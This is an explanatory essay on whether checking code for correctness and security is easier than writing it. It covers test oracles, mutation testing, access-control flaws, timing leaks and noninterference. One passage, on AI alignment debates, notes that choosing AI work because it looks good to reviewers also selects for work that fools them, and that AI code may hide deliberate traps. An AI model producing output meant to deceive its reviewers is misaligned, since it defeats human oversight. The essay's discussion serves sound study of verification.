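# Judging the correctness and security of code compared with writing it

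## What counts as correct and secure code, and who or what judges it

Judging code means finding out whether a program does what it should and whether anyone can misuse it. Programmers check almost every change they make to software by running the program, using other programs to search the code for mistakes, and asking colleagues to read it. Judging code has a reputation for being easier than writing it because anyone can run a program and see what comes out, which nobody can do with an essay or an economic policy.

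Whether code deserves that reputation matters more than it did a few years ago. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) says it was luck that reviewing used to keep up with writing, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run programs and propose code changes over many steps, now produce a thousand lines in less time than he needs to read a paragraph, while people read no faster than before.

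### One small change, from request to deployment

Suppose a shop manager asks a programmer, in one sentence, to let customers see their invoices online. The programmer has to build an endpoint, an address on the shop's web server that takes a request (here, an invoice number) and sends back data (here, the invoice). The manager's sentence is the beginning of a specification, a statement of what a program must and must not do. Most of the specification stays in people's heads, including the rule that customers may see only their own invoices.

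MITRE's *CWE-566*, an entry in the American non-profit's public catalogue of software weaknesses, contains almost the same endpoint, written in the programming language C#. The code converts the invoice number that the user submits to a 16-bit integer and fetches the invoice with that number from a database. It sends the number separately from the database command, which is written in a language called SQL. This prevents one kind of attack, SQL injection, in which an outsider enters a command where a number belongs and the database runs it. A similar snippet on the teaching site CodePath is vulnerable to SQL injection because it pastes the number straight into the text of the command.

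Two defects remain. The first, which MITRE's catalogue entry discusses, is that the code never checks who is requesting an invoice. The web page shows each customer a list of their own invoices, and the programmer assumed that every request would come from that list. An attacker can bypass the page, send the server any number, and read another customer's invoice. The catalogue entry does not discuss the second defect, which is that the code stores the invoice number as a signed 16-bit integer. Such an integer cannot hold a number above 32,767, so a customer who tries to open invoice 32,768 will get an error.

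Both are bugs, places where the program departs from its specification. Only the missing check is a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can use to make software break its security rules. The definition in *Software Vulnerability*, from the US standards agency NIST, also depends on whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. In *BF Software Security Concepts*, Irena Bojanova of NIST treats a vulnerability as a chain in which a defect causes an error, which leads to further errors until an attacker can exploit one of them. The shop's chain is very short, and it is a common one. Broken access control, the category that includes the missing check, ranks first in the 2025 list of web security risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation, as CodePath notes.

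A compiler translates code into a form that a machine can execute, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. It would reject MITRE's sample, which names a type "int16" that C# spells "Int16". If that letter were corrected, the compiler would not reject the sample for its missing ownership check.

The programmer also writes a test suite, a set of inputs with checks on the program's behaviour for each. One test, which passes, logs in as the owner of invoice 1,041, requests the invoice, and compares its total with a figure the programmer worked out by hand. Whatever determines whether an output is right is called a test oracle, and finding one is often the hard part of testing.

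The next step is the pull request, a proposed code change that other people review before it joins the project. GitHub's guide *About pull requests* describes the stages. The programmer works on a branch, a separate line of development, and opens a pull request to bring it into the main one. Automated tests, builds and code scans run, colleagues comment on individual lines, and the programmer revises. A maintainer, the person responsible for accepting or rejecting changes, then merges the branch. The shop then deploys the merged version, putting it on the servers its customers use. In this example, every automated check passed, and the reviewer saw that the query resists injection and approved the change. Yet a customer can still read someone else's invoice by changing a digit in the request.

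### The judges

The table runs roughly from the weakest and cheapest judge to the strongest and most expensive.

| Judge | What a pass means | The invoice endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code once | The program gave an acceptable result for one input on one occasion | The programmer sees the right invoice |
| Test suite | Every input in the suite gave the result that its author expected | Passes, unless somebody wrote a test that logs in as the wrong customer or uses a number above 32,767 |
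| Static analysis (checking code without running it) | The tool found none of the patterns it searches for | A tool may flag the path from the user's number to the database, if its rules cover missing permission checks |
| Type checking | No operation receives a kind of value that the language forbids | Stops a word from standing where a number belongs; a stranger's invoice number is still a number |
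| Human review | Somebody read the change and saw no reason to block it | Depends on whether the reader thinks about other customers |
| AI review | A model read the change and reported nothing serious | Depends on whether the model infers a rule that nobody wrote down |
| Proof | For every input, the program meets its written specification, under the assumptions of the proof | Rules out the leak only if the specification contains the ownership rule |

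The table's order is only a rough ranking. A type checker costs almost nothing to run and covers every possible execution, but only for a narrow property. A human reviewer might notice any kind of defect but can't guarantee finding it. AI review usually costs less than a colleague's time, and it sits below human review in the table because it came later and people still argue about its strength. Sound static analysis tools miss no violation of the property they check, within stated assumptions, while other static analysis tools accept misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. According to MITRE, a static analysis tool would look for the invoice flaw by modeling how data moves through the program, then searching for suspicious routes from an outside input to a sensitive operation. MITRE rates this method's effectiveness as high, but says in the same entry that it finds "some instances" of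 the weakness.

Teams combine these judges. Osmani would give a change to a configuration file a quick automatic check and a glance. He would check code that handles payments with types, tests, two different AI reviewers, a human who owns that system, and a separate security pass. He thinks AI reviewers catch many real bugs but cannot judge whether a change was the right one to build. They also rarely flag a requirement that nobody thought to write down, such as the shop's ownership rule.

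When code passes a security check, the result covers only the attacks that were tried or assumed. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) points out in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that cryptographers can never declare an algorithm secure. They can only break it or report that clever people spent many hours trying and failed, and a cleverer person with more time might still succeed. A proof partly avoids this problem. But according to *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026), an essay from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, a proof that a program is correct shows it to be secure only under a particular threat model, which lists the expected attackers and what they can do. A proof about the invoice endpoint might assume that attackers come in through the web. It would not cover someone who steals the database server, so the shop would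 need a new proof if it started to worry about that person.

### Passing the tests, satisfying the user, withstanding an attacker

When people say that a program "works", they may mean that it passes its tests, that it does what the user wanted, or that an attacker can't misuse it. The invoice endpoint passes its tests, but it doesn't do what the shop wanted because it will fail at invoice 32,768. An attacker can also misuse it today.

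Tests don't fully capture what people want from code because somebody has to choose the tests. Alperen Keles, who writes on software verification, distinguishes the facts a machine can check from people's decisions about which facts to check, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. A test suite is one person's partial reading of the specification. Researchers call a change that passes the available tests a "plausible patch", whether or not it is correct. The invoice endpoint is an example.

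Security overlaps with what the user wanted, but it also includes requirements most users don't think to ask for. Suppose the programmer fixes the endpoint so that it answers "not your invoice" when the number belongs to another customer and "no such invoice" when the number is unused. The manager is satisfied, and no customer can read a stranger's bill. But a competitor with an account can now try numbers in turn and work out how many invoices the shop has issued. Ordinary customers would never send that series of requests. Attackers choose inputs for the harm they do, so a program's good behavior on the usual inputs is little evidence that it is secure.

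### Cheap judging and accurate judging

"Easier to check" can mean that checking takes less effort, or that checkers get the answer right. Checking can take little effort and still be inaccurate. For example, a maintainer who approves every pull request after ten seconds will also approve the ones with bugs.

An example from outside programming shows that judging work can take far less effort than producing it, but it is much weaker evidence that the judgments are accurate. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he worked on AI safety at OpenAI, compares writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with reviewing it. Writing takes more than 1,000 hours, over 80 times the 12 hours needed for four three-hour reviews. When the conference gave the same papers to separate committees, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77%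 of the time, which Leike finds remarkably high for so little effort. But two committees can agree and both be wrong, and some agreement is due to chance: if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them on average.

The same caution applies to any figure for how long code review takes. A comparison with writing time needs to hold constant the number of missed defects, meaning real defects the reviewer does not report, and account for the harm a miss could do. Osmani calls the damage when something breaks the "blast radius". If one customer sees an error page, the shop has to apologize, but a leak of every invoice could put it out of business. A reviewer who is good enough to review the number limit may therefore not be good enough to review the ownership check.

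### The claim, and the objection to it

Leike considers it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His formal reason comes from the theory of computation, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they are right, many problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. He also gives everyday examples, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. He builds a research strategy on this principle. AI systems would do much of the work of making AI safe, and people would judge the results.

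In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike concedes that people are not very good at finding bugs in code. He says they do much better once a second AI system identifies the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, because confirming a reported bug is easier than discovering it. He adds that reviewers who fear the code contains a deliberate trap cannot simply run it to see what happens, and that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

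In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, while others are close to symmetrical. Instagram took a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. Following somebody else's data-processing program and confirming that it works, however, can take as long as writing one. People can also create the asymmetry by preparing a test suite with ample coverage, which makes it quick to check any number of solutions. This matters to Wei because he expects AI training to succeed in proportion to how verifiable a task is. But his layperson verifies only that Instagram works for a layperson, and would have found nothing wrong when clicking through the shop's invoice page.

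In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth traces a broad disagreement with a colleague, Paul Christiano, to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. If they are, delegating work and checking the results is a sound way to get nearly anything done. Wentworth thinks they are not. He argues that the intuition from NP is close to circular, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, verifying a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. He holds that writing secure software is likewise easier than verifying that a given program is secure, since the verifier must account for all possible inputs, including those an adversary would choose.

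In a related objection, one commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another essay by Leike, argues that selecting work for looking good to a reviewer also selects for work that fools the reviewer.

Leike and Wentworth are partly talking about different jobs. If a colleague says "log in as another customer and ask for invoice 1,041", the programmer can confirm the flaw in a minute. Leike's argument relies on this sort of checking. Wentworth has in mind certifying that the endpoint has no flaw of any kind. They disagree about whether a supply of good bug reports can replace such a certificate, which depends on how many flaws go unreported.

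Theory can establish what no test suite or tool could do with any amount of resources, but it is a poor guide to how often the impossible cases occur in practice. Studies of automatic checkers measure how many known flaws they catch and how many false alarms they raise, but can't count the flaws that nobody has found. Auditors can re-examine code that passed its tests, which gives an error rate for those tests and those programs. Experimenters who plant defects and then watch people or AI models review the code know the right answers in advance, though the setting is artificial. Timed comparisons are the most direct evidence of how much effort reviewing takes, but they mean little unless somebody also measures what the reviewers missed. Company records and surveys cover real work on a larger scale than any experiment. However, they seldom isolate a cause, and some come from firms with a product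 to sell. Osmani, who relies on figures from CodeRabbit and Faros AI, warns readers that both companies sell into the market they are measuring.

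## The theory of what a test suite can establish

When a test fails in the same way every time, it comes close to proving a defect. Anyone can rerun it without having to trust the person who reported the problem, and after a programmer changes the code, the same test shows whether the failure has gone. Tests are also easy to repeat. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google runs 500 million tests a day to check 60,000 code changes.

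A failing test proves a defect only if the program caused the failure and the expected result is right. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected real bugs from five Java programs. They took 836 pairs of versions, from just before and just after a recorded repair, and looked for a test that failed on the old version because of the bug and passed on the new one. They found one for 437 pairs. They inspected the failing tests by hand because some failed for other reasons, such as depending on chance or on another test.

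Rerunning a failed test confirms only that one failure is fixed. Suppose a shop's programmer adds a test that logs in as one customer and requests invoice 1,041, which belongs to another. A patch that blocks access to only that invoice would pass the test and leave every other invoice exposed.

### What passing tests leave open

A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 10^22 years to test them all, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

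The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he discussed exceptions in the same text. If a function has finitely many inputs, somebody can try them all. The shop's 16-bit invoice number has only 65,536 values, so a computer could request every one in minutes. But the right response also depends on who is logged in, and with 10,000 customers there are 655 million combinations for a single state of the database.

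A finite test suite that leaves some inputs untested cannot distinguish the correct program from every incorrect one. A program that stores the expected answer to each test and returns zero for all other inputs would pass. That example is contrived, but ordinary buggy programs can also match the correct one on every tested input.

No tool can always determine whether a program is correct by examining its code. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

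No tool can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. If one could, a programmer could use it to find out whether any program P ever stops. The programmer would write a new program that first runs P, ignores its result, and then sorts its input with a method known to work. The new program sorts correctly if and only if P stops, so the tool would also decide whether P stops. No general method can do that for every program.

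The theorem allows a tool to succeed on most of the programs that people write, or to answer "don't know" on the hard ones. Strictly, it also concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. Real computers have finitely many states, but far too many to check one by one.

### Finding a test oracle

Testing a program requires a way to judge whether its output is correct, as well as an input to run it on. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker discussed programs that people write because they do not know the answer. An engineer who writes a simulation to find out how a new bridge will sway has no list of correct results to compare its output with.

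In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function from a sequence *a* of inputs and observations to true or false, which means it may give no verdict in some cases. They measure an oracle D against an imaginary ground truth G that is always right. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so everything it accepts is correct. An unsound oracle lets defects through. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so it accepts everything correct. An incomplete oracle raises false alarms.

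Most testers have no such function. Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and found that 317 dealt with oracles based on formal specifications, while 56 dealt with the lack of any automatic oracle. Yet they write that in most industrial testing, the tester has neither formal specifications nor automated oracles and has to check the behavior by hand. Researchers have proposed several substitutes.

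A tester can check a program against another implementation of the same task by running both on the same input and comparing the outputs. If one of them is trusted, it serves as a reference implementation. Differential testing doesn't require a trusted program. The tester runs two or more existing programs, such as rival compilers, and investigates any disagreement. If the specification allows only one answer, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because the programs may share a mistake.

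If two programs each failed on one input in a thousand, and did so independently, they would fail together on one in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million further inputs. The versions were individually quite reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Programmers working separately had failed on the same hard cases. The experiment covers one problem and student programmers, so its rate of shared failures may not carry over to other software, but it shows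 that we can't simply multiply the programs' failure rates together.

Regression testing uses the previous version of a program as a second implementation to compare the new version against. This catches accidental changes well, but it treats any bug in the old version as correct behavior.

A metamorphic relation describes how a program's outputs for different inputs should relate, so a tester can check it without knowing the right output for any of them. Barr and colleagues give the exponential function as an example. A tester who doesn't know e^0.3 can still run the program on 0.3 and −0.3, multiply the results and check that the product is 1, allowing for rounding. The check is only partial, since a program that returns 1 for every input also passes.

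The invoice endpoint has a useful relation of this kind. If every invoice belongs to one customer, the tester can request the same invoice number from two accounts and check that at most one receives the invoice. This check would expose the leak even if the tester doesn't know who owns the invoice.

In property-based testing, the programmer writes down a property that should hold for every input. A tool such as QuickCheck or Hypothesis then generates random inputs, looks for one that breaks the property, and tries to shrink it to a smaller example that a person can understand. The property may be a metamorphic relation, agreement with a reference implementation, or a simple condition on one output. The programmer no longer has to invent inputs but still has to think of the property.

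Some behavior, such as crashing, is wrong in nearly every program. Barr and colleagues call a test oracle that relies on this general knowledge an implicit oracle. Fuzzing tools feed a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and watch for crashes, so they need no specification of what the program should do. A fuzzer would probably find the error at invoice 32,768, but it would miss the leak, because the program returns a stranger's invoice without crashing.

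Experiments by Just and colleagues suggest how many bugs a test suite can miss if it checks only for crashes. JCrasher, a tool that tries to make Java programs crash, detected 2 of the 350 real bugs on which they could use it. EvoSuite, which also writes checks on the program's results, detected 182 of 354. The tools generate different inputs too, so the added checks do not explain the whole gap.

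When all other ways of checking a program's output fail, a person checks it. People can use expectations that nobody wrote down, but they are slow and make mistakes. In one experiment that Barr and colleagues describe, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules proposed by Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and proposes rules the program seems to obey. In other studies in their survey, people judged test results faster and more accurately when the generated text looked like real language instead of random letters.

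### A sorting test as a partial specification

Suppose a programmer tests a sorting function by generating random lists and checking that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list will pass however many tests are run, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The check accepts every correctly sorted list but also accepts some wrong outputs, so in Barr and colleagues' terms it is complete but not sound.

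The table shows what happens when the input is [3, 1, 3] and the programmer tries some additional checks.

| Output | In order | Same length as input | Same values, ignoring repeats | Same count of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| [0, 0, 0] | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| [1, 3] | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| [1, 1, 3] | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| [1, 3, 3] | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

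Checking the length excludes the empty list but accepts three zeros. Only the last check, which counts how often each value occurs, excludes all four wrong outputs. For a list of whole numbers, only one output has both the correct order and the correct counts, so checking both rejects every wrong output on a tested input. These checks are also faster than sorting by comparisons when lists are long. Comparing neighbors and tallying values takes time roughly proportional to the list's length, while sorting time grows faster than the length.

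Even then, much remains unchecked. The function might fail on inputs the suite doesn't include, take an hour on a long list, overwrite the caller's original data, or send a copy of it somewhere. And if the shop sorts customer records by surname, order and counts no longer determine the output, because two customers named Smith could appear in either order. The shop may want to keep them in the order they signed up.

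### Grading a test suite

Programmers usually judge how thorough a test suite is by its code coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. A suite that runs 80 of a program's 100 executable statements has 80% statement coverage. Low coverage means that much of the code is never run by any test, but a suite can have high coverage without checking anything. For example, a test that calls the sorting function and ignores the result may cover every line of it.

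Just and colleagues built 480 pairs of test suites in which the second suite differed from the first by one added or strengthened test that exposed a real bug. In 258 of those pairs, the first suite missed the bug even though it covered at least as many statements as the second.

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". The tool then runs the suite on every mutant, and the suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that some test could kill. If a tool creates 100 mutants, 10 of them behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. If the suite kills 72 of the other 90, the score is 72/90, or 80%.

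Some mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate change, behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts upward by one and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is at least 10 does the same thing. No general method can identify all such mutants, so researchers often assume that any mutant the full test suite misses is equivalent to the original. In the five Java programs studied in the paper, this assumption excluded up to 35% of the mutants, some of which were probably missed because of real gaps in the tests.

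Inozemtseva and Holmes mainly investigated whether a suite's coverage predicts how well it kills mutants. They assembled 31,000 suites by randomly selecting tests that the programs' developers had written. Across suites of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. But larger suites have more coverage and kill more mutants because they contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of the same size, the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.85 for one program and to about zero for another. They advised developers to use coverage to find untested code rather than as a target.

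*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes co-wrote, disputes the method behind that advice. Coverage and size rise together, so holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection. Developers also don't write tests by choosing a number and then drawing that many at random.

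Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in later work that applied the same approach to mutants and real bugs. A suite either detects a particular bug or it doesn't, which limits the observable correlation. For one bug, a random tenth of the available tests would detect it 91% of the time. The correlation between mutants killed and detection of that bug could be at most 0.56, however strong the underlying relationship was.

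In a different experiment, on 231 real bugs, researchers built test suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it covered something new or, in a separate run, killed a new mutant. Both methods caught more bugs on average than the same number of randomly chosen tests. Choosing tests by coverage did at least as well as choosing them by mutants killed until there was nothing left to cover. After that, choosing by mutants killed found more bugs. Suites trimmed to preserve coverage lost much of their ability to detect bugs, while most suites trimmed to preserve the mutation score kept that ability.

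I would not read this as rescuing a coverage target.

Coverage helps a developer choose the next test to write, but a suite that runs 90% of the code may still miss many of its bugs.

Mutation scores are useful only if artificial faults resemble real ones. Just and colleagues examined 357 real bugs and found that 73% were coupled to common kinds of mutant, meaning that tests that kill those mutants tend to expose the bug too. Another 10% would need new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no link to mutants. They also found that mutation scores correlated with the detection of real bugs better than statement coverage did. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) measured coupling on a graded scale for 144 other real bugs and found a strongly coupled mutant for only about half of them. Both results probably overstate how well the method works, because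 researchers can only study bugs that somebody has found. Just and colleagues also needed a test that reproduced each bug.

Google shows mutants to programmers during code review, at most one per line and seven per file. Petrović and colleagues analyzed almost 15 million of them and found that programmers wrote more tests for files where they had seen mutants more often. Files with only coverage reports showed no such increase. The comparison was not randomized, though the researchers tested and rejected several other explanations. Google's tool can swap arithmetic, logical and comparison operators, insert an operator, or remove a block of code. None of these changes adds a missing ownership check, so the invoice endpoint's tests could kill every mutant without detecting the leak.

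### The rule of three

Random testing can put a limit on how often a program will fail in use, which coverage and mutation scores cannot do. If the program fails on a fraction p of inputs, then n independent random inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

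By the "rule of three", if n random tests all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time. So 300 passing tests show, with that confidence, that the rate is below about 1%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million passing tests.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from the inputs the program will receive in use. For the invoice endpoint, a tester might replay three million recorded requests. Hardly any customer asks for somebody else's invoice, so all three million could pass while an attacker could still exploit the leak. The rule also assumes that usage stays the same. The defect that appears at invoice 32,768 causes no failures before the shop issues that invoice, and afterwards it affects every new one. Finally, the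 rule assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, at random, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Tests written by language models

When a language model writes the tests as well as the code, it may derive the expected results from that code. For the invoice endpoint, it might write a test that requests invoice 32,768 and expects an error. The test would pass, might raise coverage, and would fail once somebody fixed the bug.

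*Design Choices Made by LLM-Based Test Generators Prevent Them from Finding Bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) shows that some tools run the tests a model proposes and keep only those that pass. This removes broken tests, but also any correct test that exposes a bug in the current code.

Dong Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* that tests models wrote from incorrect versions of real-world code were 47% worse at detecting bugs than tests they wrote from correct versions. Giving the models a plain-language description of what the code should do improved the tests, presumably because the description supplied some of the missing specification.

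Older test generators have the same weakness, and experiments can hide it. Just and colleagues evaluated three of them by generating tests from the repaired version of each program, which a programmer with an undiscovered bug would not have, and then running the tests on the faulty version. Together, the tools detected 198 of the 357 bugs.

Tests that record current behavior can still catch future mistakes. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), by Christopher Foster, Mark Harman and colleagues, describes a system that uses a language model to plant privacy faults in code and then write tests that catch them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests offered to them, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Because the tests have to pass on the existing code, they can catch new faults of those kinds but cannot expose existing ones.

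To find existing bugs, a model needs some other source for the expected behavior. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz et al., 2025), an AI agent inferred properties from the documentation, names and code of 100 Python packages, then searched for inputs that violated those properties. The researchers reviewed a sample of its bug reports by hand and found that 56% described valid bugs. In the rest, the agent had tested for behavior the software was never meant to have, or had made some other mistake, and a person had to separate these reports from the valid ones.

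## The theory of why security properties resist testing

The rule of three bounds how often a program fails when ordinary customers choose the inputs, but not when an attacker searches for the one input that makes it fail. Even if a tester could try every input, many vulnerabilities would still be hard to detect because they consist of a missing check, and some leaks would appear only when someone compared several runs of the program.

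### The attacker chooses the input

Suppose someone hides a back door in the shop's login code, so that anyone who submits one particular 64-bit number becomes an administrator. A random test has one chance in 2^64 of submitting that number. At a billion tests per second, a tester would need about 585 years on average to hit it. A failure rate of one in 2^64 would be superb in ordinary use, but it gives no protection against the person who planted the number, or anyone else who knows it, because they need only one attempt.

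A coverage-guided fuzzer does better than blind guessing because it keeps any input that reaches new code and then tries variations of it. If the login code compares the secret number one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, each correct byte takes the fuzzer a little further into the program. It can then find the eight bytes separately, with 256 possibilities for each, in at most 2,048 well-chosen tries. But whoever planted the back door can store a cryptographic hash of the number, a scrambled value computed from it, instead of the number itself, and compare that with the hash of whatever the user submits. A nearly correct guess then gets the fuzzer no further than a bad one, and someone who reads the code will see a back door but not the number that opens it.

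### The check that nobody wrote

Almost any invoice number will trigger the leak, but a test that doesn't check who owns the invoice will still pass.

Code coverage doesn't reveal the missing ownership check. A test in which the owner requests invoice 1,041 may reach 100% coverage of the endpoint, because coverage only measures lines that exist. Functional tests also tend to verify that customers can do what they should be able to do, while this defect lets them do something nobody requested.

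To catch a missing permission check, somebody has to state who may do what. An online shop could draw up an access control matrix, a table with a row for each user, a column for each invoice, and the permitted operations in each cell. With 10,000 customers and 30,000 invoices, the table would have 300 million cells, but the rule "only the owner may read an invoice" settles the read permission in all of them. The programmer must remember to make such a decision for every operation, including downloading the invoice, emailing a copy and deleting it. If the site has 40 operations and five kinds of user, that makes 200 decisions, and a test suite that covers only the permitted combinations will not check whether the forbidden ones are blocked.

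*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) divides securing a system into four stages: determining what a community needs, expressing those needs as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the last stage is purely mathematical. Needs differ between organizations. One shop may want its accountant to read every invoice while another may not, and a tool cannot recover that decision from code that omits it.

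### What a single run can show

Even a complete access control matrix leaves out some leaks. Computer scientists describe these leaks using traces. A trace is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that a program passes through in one run. A state can include the contents of memory, the messages sent so far, and the time. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever, so every trace is infinite.

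*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property P as a set of acceptable traces. A program whose set of traces is T satisfies P if T ⊆ P, meaning that every run is acceptable. The paper then defines two kinds of property.

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Write σ for a trace, σᵢ for its first i states, and β for an infinite continuation. P is a safety property if the following holds for every σ:

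σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. The ownership rule is a safety property because the server cannot take back an invoice it has sent to a stranger. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general formula for access control, which requires that at every step of a trace, the rights an operation needs are among those the access control matrix grants to the user who requested it. So one run is enough to expose the invoice leak, once somebody has written the rule.

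A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P. For example, a server may be required to eventually answer every request. A tester who has waited an hour can't rule out an answer in the next minute, so no finite test can show that the server violates the requirement. In practice, testers set a deadline. "The server answers within ten seconds" is a safety property, and a test can show a violation by observing a slower response.

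Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of this kind is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it eventually stops".

### Secrets that only a pair of runs reveals

Suppose the shop keeps a private list of customers it suspects of fraud. When a customer places an order, the site replies with a delivery estimate. The table shows three possible versions of the program, each given the same order.

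| Version | Reply to a trusted customer | Reply to a suspect | Reveals who is on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 days | 2 days | No |
| B | 3 days | 3 days | No |
| C | 2 days | 3 days | Yes |

In version C, a trusted customer is told "2 days", just as in version A, and a suspect is told "3 days", just as in version B, so neither reply looks suspicious on its own. Any rule applied to one run at a time that accepts A and B must therefore accept both runs of C, and the leak shows only when the two runs are compared.

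Goguen and Meseguer's term for the missing guarantee is noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands by users of the system, and let w − G be the same sequence with every command by group G deleted. Write see(u, w) for what user u sees after w. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w and every u in G′:

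see(u, w) = see(u, w − G)

In the shop, G is the staff who edit the fraud list and G′ is the customers. If a staff member gives the command to mark a customer as a suspect, version C replies "3 days" to that customer. Without the command it replies "2 days", so the command interferes with what the customer sees.

Clarkson and Schneider call this more general kind of requirement a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, while a hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable sets of traces. A program whose set of traces is T satisfies H if T ∈ H, so the judgment applies to all of the program's runs together. All the information-flow rules they investigated needed hyperproperties.

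For a program that makes no random choices, a common version of noninterference compares every pair of traces t and t′:

public inputs of t = public inputs of t′ ⇒ public outputs of t = public outputs of t′

A tester can look for violations by running the program twice with the same order but different fraud lists and comparing the replies. This metamorphic test finds a leak only if the tester tries the right pair of inputs and compares everything an attacker can observe.

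### A password check that leaks through timing

An attacker can also observe how long the program takes. Suppose a program compares an eight-letter guess with the secret password one letter at a time, stops at the first mismatch, and replies "wrong password". It gives the right answer for every guess, so functional tests of its replies will always pass. If the password is "sunlight", the comparisons go as follows.

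| Guess | Letters compared | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| aaaaaaaa | 1 | Wrong password |
| saaaaaaa | 2 | Wrong password |
| suaaaaaa | 3 | Wrong password |
| sunlight | 8 | Welcome |

An attacker who can measure the time the extra comparison takes can try each possible first letter, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the second. Finding the password takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 different guesses, compared with up to 26^8, or about 209 billion, without the timing information. A real attacker would have to repeat each guess many times, because network delays are much longer than the time needed to compare two letters. Well-run sites store hashes instead of passwords, but the same mistake can occur when programs compare secret tokens and digital signatures.

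The programmer can remove this leak by comparing all eight letters every time. The program still violates strict noninterference, because its reply depends on the password, but a login page has to reveal whether a guess is right. Security researchers call such a deliberate release declassification, and a workable rule has to allow it while forbidding anything more. Under such a rule, any two passwords that differ from a given guess should produce the same reply in the same time. The faulty program breaks this rule for the guess "saaaaaaa", because it compares two letters if the password is "sunlight" but only one if it is "midnight".

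### Turning two runs into one

Most tools that check programs automatically are built for properties of single runs. Self-composition lets them check pairs. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, develop the method, which works like this for the delivery estimates:

1. Copy the program and rename every variable in the copy, so that "days" becomes "days2" and the two copies cannot affect each other.
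2. Assume that both copies receive the same order, but leave their fraud lists free to differ.
3. Run the original and then the copy, as a single program.
4. Check at the end that "days" equals "days2".
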